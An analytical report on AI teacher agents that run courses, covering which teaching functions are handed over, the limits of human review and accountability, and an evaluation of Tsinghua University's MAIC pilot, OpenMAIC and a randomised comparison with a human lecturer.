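# AI teacher agents that run courses: oversight, accountability and the work left to humans

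## What is handed to an AI teacher, and who answers for the result

An AI teacher agent is an AI system that delivers a lesson and decides what to say or do next, rather than only answering when asked. Most current agents use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tsinghua University in Beijing has run courses with such agents. Alpha School, a group of private schools in the United States, uses software for academic teaching and employs adults to motivate the pupils.

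An ordinary lesson might be fifty minutes on linear equations for twenty-five thirteen-year-olds. The work an institution hands over for such a lesson divides into eight functions.

| Function | In the equations lesson |
|---|---|
| Choosing the curriculum | Someone decided that pupils of this age learn linear equations, and before quadratic ones |
| Making the material | The teacher writes the worked examples and the worksheet |
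| Pacing | She sees blank faces, adds a third example and drops the last exercise |
| Answering questions | A boy asks why the sign changes when a term crosses the equals sign |
| Motivating | She talks a girl who has given up into trying one more problem |
| Watching over welfare | She notices that a pupil has again come in hungry, and reports it |
| Assessing | She marks the quiz at the end |
| Certifying | The school puts a grade on the year's report and stands behind it |

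Pacing means deciding how fast a student goes through the material and when to move to the next topic. British schools call the welfare function safeguarding, the duty to notice and act on signs that a student is at risk of harm.

An "AI-run classroom" can mean handing over any combination of the eight functions. If a school either keeps or hands over each one, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements, and 255 of them hand over at least one function. Most would make little sense, but two schools with the same label can still have little in common. A school also learns nothing about the other functions by checking one. For example, a teacher who reads every worked example for mathematical errors will not learn from them that a pupil is hungry.

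How much the software does unprompted also matters. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) covers 52 studies and distinguishes reactive agents from proactive ones. A reactive agent answers when a student asks it something, while the teacher continues to run the lesson. A proactive agent can run the lesson itself, including deciding when the class has spent enough time on linear equations. One astronomy system in the review has separate software roles for delivering content, guiding activities and explaining things in conversation.

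When an AI tutor that only answers students' requests gets something wrong, the teacher may catch it in the next exercise. An agent that runs the lesson can also fail by skipping an example or moving on a week too early, and students rarely complain about a missing explanation.

### Prior approval, live supervision and after-the-fact review

Under prior approval, a human must accept each AI output before the student sees it. The delay matters little for an essay due back later in the week, but it seriously disrupts a live lesson because the student must wait for someone to approve the AI's reply. Even outside live lessons, a teacher may want to review only the grade before it is released. One engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) liked the software's quick first-pass feedback because students could improve their work right away,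 with no teacher reading it first, but added: "I still review and make final grading decisions."

The human reviewer is the weak point because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Reviewers may miss problems the system failed to flag (errors of omission) or follow its bad advice (errors of commission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

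In the experiment reported in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each read one piece of feedback on a mathematics learning goal and guessed whether an expert, a fellow trainee or an LLM had written it. They recognised the LLM's messages 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, and their guesses followed the length of the message rather than its quality. This is only indirect evidence about reviewing, because identifying an author is a different skill from finding an error, but a reviewer who goes by length is not checking quality. Reviewers also can't approve feedback that the system never produced. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which AI feedback was timely on simple tasks but lacked the sense of context needed to identify missed teachable moments.

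Live supervision lets the AI act on its own while a human watches and can step in. In one version, which the researcher Inge Molenaar calls "conditional automation", the AI leads the instruction and the teacher monitors it, as Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima recount in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*. This means paying an adult for every lesson. What that adult misses depends on who it is. A guide or learning coach, who motivates and supervises students but does not teach the subject, may see at once that a girl is close to tears but not know that the AI has just taught her a false rule. A mathematician reading the transcripts from home may spot the false rule without realizing that she is upset.

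In after-the-fact review, humans check samples, complaints or results once the teaching has taken place. This kind of check takes the least effort, but it comes too late for the students whose lessons went wrong. It also misses many problems, because a student who has confidently learned something false has no reason to complain, and exam results are a poor measure of welfare.

A short calculation shows why institutions drift towards the cheaper checks. This is an illustration with invented figures. Let *N* be the number of students, *m* the number of AI messages each receives in a week, and *t* the seconds a reviewer needs to read one properly. Reading everything takes *N* × *m* × *t* ÷ 3,600 hours a week. With *t* at 30 seconds:

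| Students | Hours at 15 messages each | Hours at 30 messages each | Hours for a 5% sample of 15 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 25 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 500 | 12.5 |

Doubling either the number of students or the messages each sends doubles the work, and doubling both quadruples it. With 2,000 students sending 15 messages each a week, the institution needs more than six full-time readers. Reading only a 5 per cent sample takes much less time but can easily miss rare mistakes. If one reply in a thousand is seriously mistaken, the course of 200 students produces three such replies a week. The chance that the sample misses all three is 0.95³, or about 0.86, so the reviewer sees none of them in roughly six weeks out of seven.

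Reviewers elsewhere face the same time pressure. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that the people overseeing decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and little time.

### Who can answer for a bad lesson

To answer for an outcome, a person must know what happened, have the power to change it and have a recognised duty to do so. Suppose an AI teacher agent taught a class a false rule for two weeks. Its developer could change the system but does not know about the class. The teacher has the duty and would have known about the error if she had read the logs, but she may only be able to switch the agent off. The people who set the budget decided how many logs anyone would read.

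Rule-makers can assign responsibility by requiring an instructor of record, the person an institution names as responsible for a course and its grades. California has laws that require a human instructor. Such requirements do not by themselves give the instructor time to read the transcripts or the means to change the system.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for what some machines do. Ordinarily the operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as its manual describes, because the operator knew what to expect, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted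 this, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation, and no operator chose it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can justly hold nobody responsible.

An LLM's developer cannot list in advance what it will tell a given student, even though the model does not usually modify itself during a course. Matthias's argument requires little more than that. In a footnote, he rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert verify every output, because if every machine could have such an expert, nobody would need the machine. That seems too quick for teaching, since reading an answer takes less time than writing one. But his objection does explain why prior approval is the check that a school buying software to save labour will most want to drop.

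The strongest reply comes from Kiener, who argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. Kiener focuses on answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons to those one has harmed, which falls short of blame. A person is answerable if she caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. For example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

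Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes because Carol's software speeds it up in a gap in the fog and Dan's fuel-efficient tyres grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, though one may have a stronger obligation to do so than the other.

By this reasoning, the developer, the teacher and the people who set the budget all owe the misled class an explanation. This closes only part of the gap, because an explanation does not correct a grade or refund a fee, and Kiener distinguishes answerability from legal liability. Gong (2025) proposes placing the main burden on people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. For a company selling courses, this points to the executives who replaced the lecturers.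 The proposal is harder to apply to a head teacher who adopted the system on official advice and gained nothing from it.

In practice somebody usually gets the blame, and Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is concerned that it is the wrong person. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open, the control room gave the operators misleading information about the cooling water, and they shut off pumps they should have left running. Headlines blamed human error. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the plane reverted to manual control under two junior pilots who had spent most of their hours monitoring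 a computer. All 228 people on board died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots. A guide supervising twenty-five pupils, each at a screen, is in a similar position, and so is an instructor of record who signs for 3,000 messages a week.

Elish's own article contains the material for a good reply. Automation has made flying much safer overall. Somebody has to be accountable, and since software cannot be, it has to be a person. A named instructor also has a reason to refuse a course she cannot check. The operator does not always take the blame, either. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the cause was known before the public heard of the accidents, and partly to the operators' inability to see the fault.

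If that is right, an AI-run school may see both patterns. Bad pacing shows up slowly in test results, which gives people time to trace it to the vendor. A welfare emergency is sudden, and the only adult in the room may be held responsible.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he gathers suggests that they mostly cannot. An oversight rule can then make things worse by making a faulty system seem safe and letting vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies justify their use of an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

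Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work, and Green discusses part of it. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistaken risk scores. And if automation bias varies with the interface and with accountability, designers and managers can reduce it. But this shows only that oversight works under some conditions, so Green's demand still applies. A school that promises parents a human check should know whether that check catches errors. It could plant wrong answers among the replies and count how many the reviewer stops.

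### What students want left to teachers

Vincoli and colleagues asked 16 German secondary-school pupils, aged 12 to 18, to react to eight storyboards of classroom scenes. The student had full control of a decision in half of the scenes and the AI did in the other half, and each scene had a good and a bad ending. The pupils were most willing to give up the choice of tasks, and one predicted that many classmates would pick easy work to get more free time. They were least willing to give up control of their learning data. They doubted that an AI could understand how classmates get on, which matters when it puts them into groups. They disagreed about help and feedback. One liked the idea of a teacher for every student, while another thought that only a person sees whether you have understood. They largely agreed that the teacher should have the last word. "I think the teacher should always be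 there because AI won't be perfect," one 16-year-old said. The pupils were volunteers responding to imagined scenes, and several could not name an AI tool they had used, so the study is better evidence of how pupils reason than of what most of them want.

Reports from real classrooms fit the pattern on marking. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary pupils disputed AI scores, especially when kind comments came with a low grade, and teachers stepped in to explain and kept the final say. Some of the distrust may be a reaction to the AI label. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* cites a large study in which students found AI feedback less credible than equivalent human feedback once they knew its source. The trainees in *AI, Expert or Peer?* also rated LLM feedback more highly when they thought a human had written it, yet they acted on it more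 than on feedback from experts or peers, and only the quality of a message was significantly associated with its use. So although students' wish for a human marker is good evidence about trust, it is poor evidence about who gives more useful feedback.

Their wishes conflict when it comes to welfare. Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, analysed 65 stories that participants wrote about university classrooms where an AI observes students and alerts the teacher. The participants feared that the system would take behaviour out of context, that bias and unequal power would affect how the teacher and AI worked together, and that students would distort the data by acting differently under observation. Some of the German pupils also disliked monitoring, and one expected to feel more anxious about facing the teacher the next day. Yet the same pupil thought that data on what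 students struggle with would let the teacher help more. To notice trouble among twenty-five students at their screens, an adult needs some of the information that those students would rather keep private.

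## Tsinghua University's courses run by AI agents

A Massive AI-empowered Course, or MAIC, is an online course in which AI agents lecture, answer questions and play the part of classmates. Computer scientists and education researchers at Tsinghua University built the system and tried it in two courses. The name plays on the massive open online course (MOOC), which offers recorded lectures to anyone with an internet connection. *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes MOOCs for giving thousands of very different people the same video at the same speed. In a MAIC, the student can interrupt the lecture, and the software decides when to go on to the next slide.

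Tsinghua had AI agents set the pace of the courses, answer students' questions and do much of the work of motivating them. People still chose the curriculum and wrote the tests. People and agents shared the work of making the course material.

### From slides to a script

Preparation begins when an instructor uploads slides. A multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, extracts the words and pictures from each slide and writes a plain description of it. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4V for the extraction. The system then arranges the slides' main points into a tree, with broad topics branching into narrower ones.

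From this material, a model that the team trained for the purpose writes a lecture script. The script also contains instructions for what the AI teacher should do besides talk. Yu and colleagues write each teaching action as a pair, (*type*, *value*), where the type is the kind of action and the value is its content. A few minutes on neural networks might look like this (the types are the team's, the values invented):

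| Type | Value |
|---|---|
| ShowFile | Slide 12, a diagram of a small network |
| ReadScript | "Each connection has a weight, and training adjusts the weights" |
| AskQuestion | A multiple-choice question on what a weight does |

Developers can add new types of action without rebuilding the rest of the system. Instructors can choose an agent's voice and teaching style, and upload extra reading for the agents to search when answering questions.

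Yu and colleagues then require instructors to check and adjust everything the system generates. They write that this "guarantees the quality and correctness" of the course, which is too strong, since tired or trusting reviewers miss things. Still, a person who knows the subject approves the material before it is used. But the instructor can't approve the agents' replies to students, which don't exist yet.

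It is unclear how much of the pilot's lectures the AI wrote. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li et al., 2024) describes SimClass, the classroom half of the project. According to the paper, SimClass needs teachers to design the slides and scripts, and automating this is left to future work. So teachers may have written or heavily reworked some of the scripts that students heard.

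### How the manager agent runs a lesson

Each student has a separate classroom and is the only human in it. The teacher agent lectures, and the assistant agent adds information and keeps order. Four ready-made agents play classmates. The Class Clown livens up the class, the Deep Thinker raises counterexamples, the Note Taker summarises and the Inquisitive Mind asks questions. Students can choose which agents to study with. In the pilot, all the agents ran on Tsinghua's own language model, GLM-4, with different written instructions for each role.

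A hidden manager agent decides who speaks next and what they do. Let *Cₜ* be the material the class has covered by time *t*, and *Hₜ* the dialogue so far, including everything the student has typed. Together with the list of roles, these make up the class state, *Sₜ*. The manager maps the state to an agent and an action:

*Sₜ* → (*aₜ*, *fₜ*)

The agent *aₜ* carries out the action *fₜ*, which changes the state. The system then waits until the student types something or a set time runs out, and the manager chooses again. Any agent can join the discussion, but only the teacher agent can present the script or turn to the next page.

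In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a student interrupts a lesson on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "I want to eat steak." The manager's choices in the middle two rows follow from the agents' replies, which the paper prints. The first and last rows show what the design implies.

| What has just happened | The manager's choice | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson has reached a slide on AGI | Teacher agent, read the script | A few sentences of lecture |
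| The student types "I want to eat steak" | Inquisitive Mind, reply | The classmate imagines a robot chef, then returns to AGI |
| The classmate has spoken | Teacher agent, reply | The teacher takes up the idea with a smart kitchen |
| The student types nothing and the time runs out | Teacher agent, read on or turn the page | The lecture continues |

The agents handle the interruption well enough. They do not scold the student, and they use steak as an example of the topic. The last row matters more for pacing, because when the student is silent, the manager chooses again and the lecture can continue. A student who has understood everything leaves the same record as one who is lost but embarrassed to type. The manager does not see the student's face, and the class state as the team defines it does not include her quiz results.

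The teacher agent also has written instructions to continue with encouraging words when students ask nothing, and to suggest leaving difficult questions for later. This is reasonable advice for a lecturer with forty minutes and a full hall, but it makes less sense in a class of one student, where nobody else is waiting.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the student does speak. When the teacher agent mentions "vanishing and exploding gradients", a problem in training neural networks, she asks whether anything will really explode. The agent explains that the problem is numerical and arises during backpropagation. She then asks what backpropagation is, and the agent explains that too. Without her two questions, the manager would have had no evidence that she didn't know a concept the lecture relied on.

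### Ratings of the scripts and of the manager

Yu and colleagues tested script-writing by asking annotators to rate scripts from 1 to 5 on four measures. For each slide, three annotators each rated every version of the script.

| Measure | MAIC's scripts | Human instructors' scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacherly tone | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Clarity | 4.25 | 4.07 |
| Support for students | 3.57 | 3.38 |
| Match with the slide | 4.18 | 3.98 |
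| Average | 4.00 | 3.86 |

The gap is small, and Yu and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. The model's average fell below that of the human scripts when it wasn't given the pictures from the slides (3.61) or the content of earlier slides (3.84).

None of the four measures covers factual accuracy. A script could explain a false rule clearly, warmly and in perfect agreement with a mistaken slide, and still score well. Scoring the match with the slide also penalizes lecturers who digress. Yu and colleagues attribute the human scores partly to instructors expanding on a topic and bringing in their own style, and some of those digressions may be the best part of the lecture. One student in the pilot found the AI's teaching "quite mechanical", rich in theory but with nothing to say about life outside the subject. The result supports using the software to draft scripts,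 but not dropping the proofreader.

To test the manager agent, the team took 500 decisions that the system had made in the two courses and asked experienced teachers and teaching assistants to mark what should happen next at each point. The manager's choices matched theirs more often when it had a description of each agent's role, but Yu and colleagues call the results "below optimal levels".

Yu and colleagues add that the agents partly make up for the manager's mistakes, because an LLM can answer most questions in any role. If the Note Taker gets a question meant for the teacher, the student may still get a good answer. This does not help much with pacing. If the teacher agent turns the page too early, a classmate agent cannot supply the missing explanation unless someone knows that it is missing. Yu and colleagues also report that the choice of speaker matters a good deal for safety-related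 messages, which the teacher agent may handle less well than the assistant agent.

Agreement with teachers is an imperfect test, because two good teachers can disagree about whether to take another question or move on. A better test would vary the manager's decisions and measure what students learned. But the comparison shows that teachers can review pacing after a lesson if someone saves the manager's decisions.

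Zhang and colleagues also compared the teaching style with that of human classrooms, using a standard scheme for coding classroom talk. They sampled ten students from each course who had finished it. The teaching side produced 82 per cent of the talk in the AI course and 86 per cent in the study-skills course, similar to the 77 per cent for expert human teachers and 83 per cent for novices in an earlier study.

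The scheme also measures the ratio of "indirect" moves, such as asking a question or taking up a student's idea, to "direct" ones, such as lecturing and giving instructions. Expert human teachers made about three indirect moves for every two direct ones. In the AI course, the ratio was 0.058, or about one to seventeen. About 90 per cent of what students said in the AI course was on their own initiative, compared with 12 per cent in the experts' classrooms.

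Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of a more democratic classroom, where students feel free to speak. By the same figures, the teacher rarely asks questions. Teachers use questions to find out whether a class has understood, so one who asks few must rely on students to say when they haven't. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low ratio partly to the amount of scripted teaching. Instructors could change this by writing more questions into the script.

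### The pilot courses

Yu and colleagues ran the courses for more than three months with over 500 student volunteers and collected more than 100,000 records of the students' activity. *AI-Powered Learning*, an article on Tsinghua University's news site, reports more than 700 students. The course *Towards Artificial General Intelligence* taught how AI works, in six modules. *How to Study in the University* covered study skills, communication and stress.

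Zhang and colleagues recruited over 400 students and paid them above the national average hourly wage, but only 118 completed every chapter, 77 in the AI course and 41 in study skills. Yu and colleagues gave their questionnaire on the AI's teaching to students who had completed the whole course, so the satisfaction figures leave out any who gave up because the lessons were too fast, too slow or too dull.

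Average scores on the AI course's module tests ranged from 53.3 per cent in module 2 to 82.4 per cent in module 4. The marking was strict, since a question could have several right answers and students had to choose all of them. The low score in module 2, which covered the fundamentals of neural networks and large models, could mean that the lesson moved too quickly, but the material or the test may have been harder.

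The final exam took place a week after the course and reused questions from the module tests. Students averaged 65 per cent, close to their 68 per cent average on the module tests, so they had kept most of what they knew. One student thought the material might not have been remembered without the module tests. People wrote those tests, which makes it harder to tell how much the AI lecturer contributed.

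The scores also do not show whether a human lecturer would have done better. Tsinghua University mentions a human-taught control group that did slightly worse in course tests, but Yu and colleagues describe no such group in the 2024 paper. Only a trial that assigns students to an AI or a human lecturer can show which does better.

In the questionnaire, students gave the AI teacher 4.12 out of 5 for communicating the goals of the course and 4.03 for encouraging them to explore new concepts. They gave it 3.51 for feedback that helped them understand their own strengths and weaknesses. Yu and colleagues suspect that this score was lower because every student got the same script. The system was meant to improve on MOOCs by adapting to each student. The agents did adapt their replies, but the lecture itself was much the same for everyone.

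MAIC offers an interactive mode and a "continuous mode", in which the chosen agents run the class from start to finish and the student cannot join in. Students tended to prefer continuous mode because it did not break their train of thought. One said that in interactive mode, the AI teacher would not go on until the student had responded to each sentence. This student had tried speaking once or twice, got no reaction one of those times, and went back to continuous mode for good.

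So the students often switched off the feature that lets the manager adjust to them. They still had some control over the pace, and some paused the lecture to reread the slide and the text, much as they would with a recorded video. This may work better for a capable university student than having an AI guess when she is ready to move on.

A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. Zhang and colleagues had another 48 students try the first chapter of a course in one of three versions: the full system, one without classmates, and one in which the teacher agent lectured without interruption. Students rated the uninterrupted lecture worst for understanding, teaching and sense of company. The classmates also seemed to encourage students to write more. In the study-skills course, students' messages averaged 15.5 words with classmates present and 8.2 without.

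The two findings are compatible. Students in continuous mode could still hear the agents talk to one another and could leave the mode at any time. The lecture in the experiment had no classmates and gave students no way to speak. Students may value being able to ask questions even if they seldom want to.

When students did speak, 61 per cent of their contributions were questions or requests for information, and 11 per cent were attempts to manage the agents or the class, such as "Please go back to the previous slide." Several students liked getting immediate answers, and one pointed out that students are often reluctant to ask questions in an ordinary lecture. Another missed being able to go up to the teacher after class and hear a different explanation.

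### Who talks, who stays silent and who learns

Students who sent more messages tended to score higher. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the number of messages a student sent and their average module score, and 0.35 for the final exam. The first correlation means that the number of messages is associated with about 12 per cent of the variation in module scores (0.34² ≈ 0.12).

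This doesn't prove that talking to the agents helped, because keen students may both write more and study more. Yu and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for students' scores in the first module, and the figure for module tests fell to 0.21. For the final exam it fell to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, though longer messages still went with better exam results. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more interaction "results in better learning outcomes", which a correlation can't establish.

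In *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents*, Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied an eight-week run of the AI course in which 312 students enrolled and 110 finished. They used a statistical method to group finishers who were similar in personality, prior knowledge and what they typed.

| Type of student | Number | Average messages | What they mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
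| Active questioners | 63 | 31 | Asked about the content, and discussed ideas |
| Responsive navigators | 33 | 27 | Steered the lesson and the agents, chatted, shared feelings |
| Silent listeners | 14 | 0 | Typed nothing |

After controlling for prior knowledge, Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in final exam scores between the three types of student. The silent students may have been thinking hard, or learning from the AI classmates' conversations. With only 14 silent students, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and it leaves out everyone who fell silent and then quit. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating silence as a problem, or the number of messages as a measure of learning.

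Just over half of the navigators' messages had nothing to do with the course content, and one asked the AI teacher to recommend somewhere for lunch. Hao and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the system distracted these students, and recommend prompts that bring them back to their task. However, the category of unrelated messages also includes attempts to regulate the lesson, which made up about a fifth of the navigators' messages and a twentieth of the questioners'. If designers train the agents to redirect every message that is not about the subject, the agents may also redirect students who ask for the lecture to slow down.

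*Mapping Student-AI Interaction Dynamics in Multi-Agent Learning Environments* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a related study of 305 students, found that those who started with less knowledge did more to build up ideas with the agents, learned more and ended the course more motivated. Students who already knew more spent their effort on steering the lesson and improved little. The paper's full title refers to reducing performance gaps, which would be a real achievement for an AI teacher, but crediting the agents with it would require a comparison group, because the same pattern could appear under a human lecturer. Students who start near the top of a test have less room to improve, and those who start at the bottom partly through bad luck tend to do better the second time.

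The number of students who complete the courses is the least certain figure. The chip company AMD, which works with the Tsinghua team, reports that 319 students completed a two-month run of the AI course. Only 110 students finished the run that enrolled 312, so AMD's figure is higher than even that run's enrolment. AMD may be describing another run, or counting everyone who took part. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for analysing and predicting dropouts from MAIC and for intervening.

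Members of the team that built MAIC wrote or co-wrote the main studies of it. They have been fairly open about its problems, including the weak feedback and the manager's errors, but nobody outside the project has repeated the results at another university.

### Who could notice a bad pacing decision

Yu and colleagues write that MAIC has "human-in-the-loop design principles", so that educators can intervene and guide the AI's decisions when necessary. The paper's list of contributions credits two team members with content review and post-class management, among other tasks, and a third with security reviews. During the pilot, experts reviewed the content regularly, and students and teachers could flag mistakes. The timing of each check matters for pacing.

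| When | Who checked | What they could catch | A page turned too early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | Instructors proofreading slides, scripts and questions | False statements, missing steps, poor questions | Only if the script itself is too fast for everyone |
| During the lesson | The student, who could pause, ask or go back | Anything she realises she has not understood | Yes, if she realises it |
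| During the lesson | The assistant agent | Digressions and disorder | Perhaps, but it is software reading the same dialogue |
| After the lesson | Experts reading output, teachers marking tests and judging the 500 decisions | Patterns of errors and weak modules | Yes, but too late for that lesson |

Tsinghua University reports that subject experts regularly monitored what the AI instructors taught. That might have included watching some lessons live, but neither the university nor the research papers describe a screen where a teacher could follow a class, an alarm to alert a teacher, or a case in which a teacher stepped in. Watching live would also have been difficult because students in the AI course logged in whenever it suited them, so the university would have needed somebody on duty day and night.

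In practice, then, the student was the one who could notice a bad pacing decision as it happened. This is good enough for some mistakes, since a student can ask about an unfamiliar word or go back a slide without holding up thirty others. It fails when she thinks she has understood something but hasn't. A lecturer might discover this by asking her to explain the idea in her own words, but the AI teacher asked few questions.

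A part-time teaching assistant could have read all the dialogue afterwards at this scale. The run that 110 students finished produced 13,855 rounds of dialogue in eight weeks. At 30 seconds a round, reading them would take about 115 hours, or 14 hours a week. Ten times as much dialogue would take 144 hours a week, and the team plans to expand to a few thousand students. Yu and colleagues concede that some errors will get through because the system produces so much. They don't report how many errors people flagged or how long it took to correct them.

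None of these checks covers students' welfare. Zhang and colleagues include an exchange in which a student types "I don't know anything. I'm so useless." The assistant agent tells the student not to give up, and the Class Clown adds that smart home assistants did not know much at first either. Zhang and colleagues present this as successful emotional support, and it may be if the student is just having a bad afternoon. But they describe no way of alerting a human to the message. The students were adults at a university with its own staff, so the agents were not their only source of help. The omission would be much more serious in a school, but it is odd even at a university, since the course teaches study skills and covers stress.

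The developers worry about handing over so much to AI. Yu and colleagues warn that MAIC reduces teachers' direct involvement, which may harm the relationships through which students grow emotionally and socially. They have encrypted and anonymised student records and audited the algorithms for fairness, but admit that bias may remain. They also recommend mixing AI classmates with human ones, because software can't fully reproduce human company. Zhang and colleagues call for careful evaluation before anyone uses such systems for real teaching, because LLMs can make things up. Their participants knew that the content was AI-generated and had agreed to take part in research.

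The project's public statements about the future of teachers are more optimistic than its paper. Liu Zhiyuan, who led the project, told Tsinghua University's news site that AI tutors would never replace human teachers, because "AI cannot replicate the ability to inspire and motivate." Yu Jifan expected the lecturer's role to become more significant as AI took over repetitive teaching. Yet Yu and colleagues write in the paper that reliance on AI could reduce opportunities for human instructors, and they list less dependence on those instructors as a benefit of the system. Either outcome is possible, depending on how universities use the hours saved. Lecturers will matter more if those hours go to seminars and office hours, but if a university employs fewer lecturers instead, the remaining staff will have less time for the proofreading and review that MAIC relies on.

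### OpenMAIC and the proofreading step

In 2026 the team released OpenMAIC, a free, open-source version. A MAIC starts with an instructor's slides, but OpenMAIC can generate the whole interactive classroom from any topic or document.

Users can still check the result before the class begins. The release of 2 June 2026 added editable outlines and a fuller editing mode, and the release of 28 June added an AI editing assistant. But OpenMAIC's overview and release notes describe these as features, not required steps, and Hong Kong Metropolitan University's user guide goes from generating a classroom to studying in it. The instructor's proofreading, which Yu and colleagues made compulsory in 2024, therefore appears to have become optional.

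How much this matters depends on who is using it. A physics lecturer who generates a class for her students can read it first, and probably should. Someone who generates a class to learn quantum physics does not know enough to check it. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and an imperfect lesson may be far better than none for a person with no access to a teacher. But when learners generate their own lessons, no other human reads them.

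The team accepts no legal responsibility for such uses. The statement published with the earlier open code for MAIC says the developers will "not be liable for any problems" arising from use of the platform, including those caused by misdirection or misuse. Free software commonly comes with such terms, and few researchers would publish their code without them. The terms do not settle whether the developers owe an explanation to someone the system has misled, which is the kind of responsibility Kiener has in mind. Unlike a student in the Tsinghua pilot, who could complain to the university that ran the course, someone who generates a course alone at home has no instructor or university to turn to.

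## A randomised comparison of an AI lecturer and a human lecturer

The evaluations of Tsinghua's pilot did not show whether students would have learned more from a person. Qin, Hao and colleagues (2025), members of the same team, then ran a randomised trial, reported in *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*. They recruited 140 undergraduates from universities in Beijing and assigned them to three groups by chance, so that they could attribute differences in results to each group's conditions.

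| | Human lecturer | Video | AI lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A live lecture | A recording | An agent called "Teacher L." |
| Pace | The lecturer sets it | The student sets it | The student can pause or speed up |
| Questions | Asked in class | Typed to a separate chatbot | Put to Teacher L. during the lecture |

The slides, scripts and voice came from the same human teacher in all three conditions, so no group had better material than another. The trial therefore tests only the delivery of a lecture. MAIC can also draft the script, but a good result here is no evidence that its drafts would teach as well as the teacher's own.

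### Scores, time and a sense of control

The course instructor wrote a test of 22 multiple-choice questions, and the team kept 16 after analysing how each had performed. Students who had the AI lecturer scored 12.8 percentage points higher than those who had the human, or about two more questions right out of 16. They also finished about 30 minutes sooner. If the result holds up, students learned more in less time, which few changes to teaching achieve.

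Students in the AI group also made more queries, on average 5.4 more than students in the live lecture and 7.0 more than students with the video. The video group had a chatbot that could draw on the course content, but they had to open it separately, which a mildly puzzled student may not bother to do.

The trial's main outcome was perceived learner control, meaning how much say students feel they have in how and how fast they learn. Qin and colleagues found no existing scale that suited both human and AI teaching, so they wrote one. Students rated four statements, including "I can decide how to allocate my time." The AI group's average was 0.732 points above the human group's and 0.416 above the video group's. The gap with the human group is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

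This result is unsurprising, though, because one of the statements was about deciding the pace of learning, which students in the AI group could do and students in the lecture could not. The scale therefore partly measures whether students noticed which group they were in. The gap between the AI and the video is more informative, because students could set their own pace in both. Being able to interrupt the AI lecturer seems to have made students feel more in charge.

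Qin and colleagues asked students about their thinking, feelings and behaviour, and found no significant difference in engagement between the groups. In their discussion, they still write that the agent increased behavioural engagement, because students taught by it asked more questions and finished sooner. The extra questions are reasonable evidence of this, but students may finish early because they are absorbed or because they are in a hurry.

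### Two accounts of the video group

Qin and colleagues contradict themselves about how well the video group did. In the text, they write that the AI group beat the video group by 0.112. In their results table, 0.112 is the amount by which the video group beat the human group. Both cannot be right, since the AI group's lead over the human group is 0.128 in both places. Converted into questions out of 16, the two accounts look like this:

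| Lead | If the text is right | If the table is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI over human | 2.0 questions | 2.0 questions |
| Video over human | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| AI over video | 1.8 | 0.3 |

If the text is right, a video with a chatbot was hardly better than a live lecture, and nearly all the gain came from the interactive agent. But if the table is right, students did almost as well with the video as with the agent, and most of the gain may come from letting them set their own pace.

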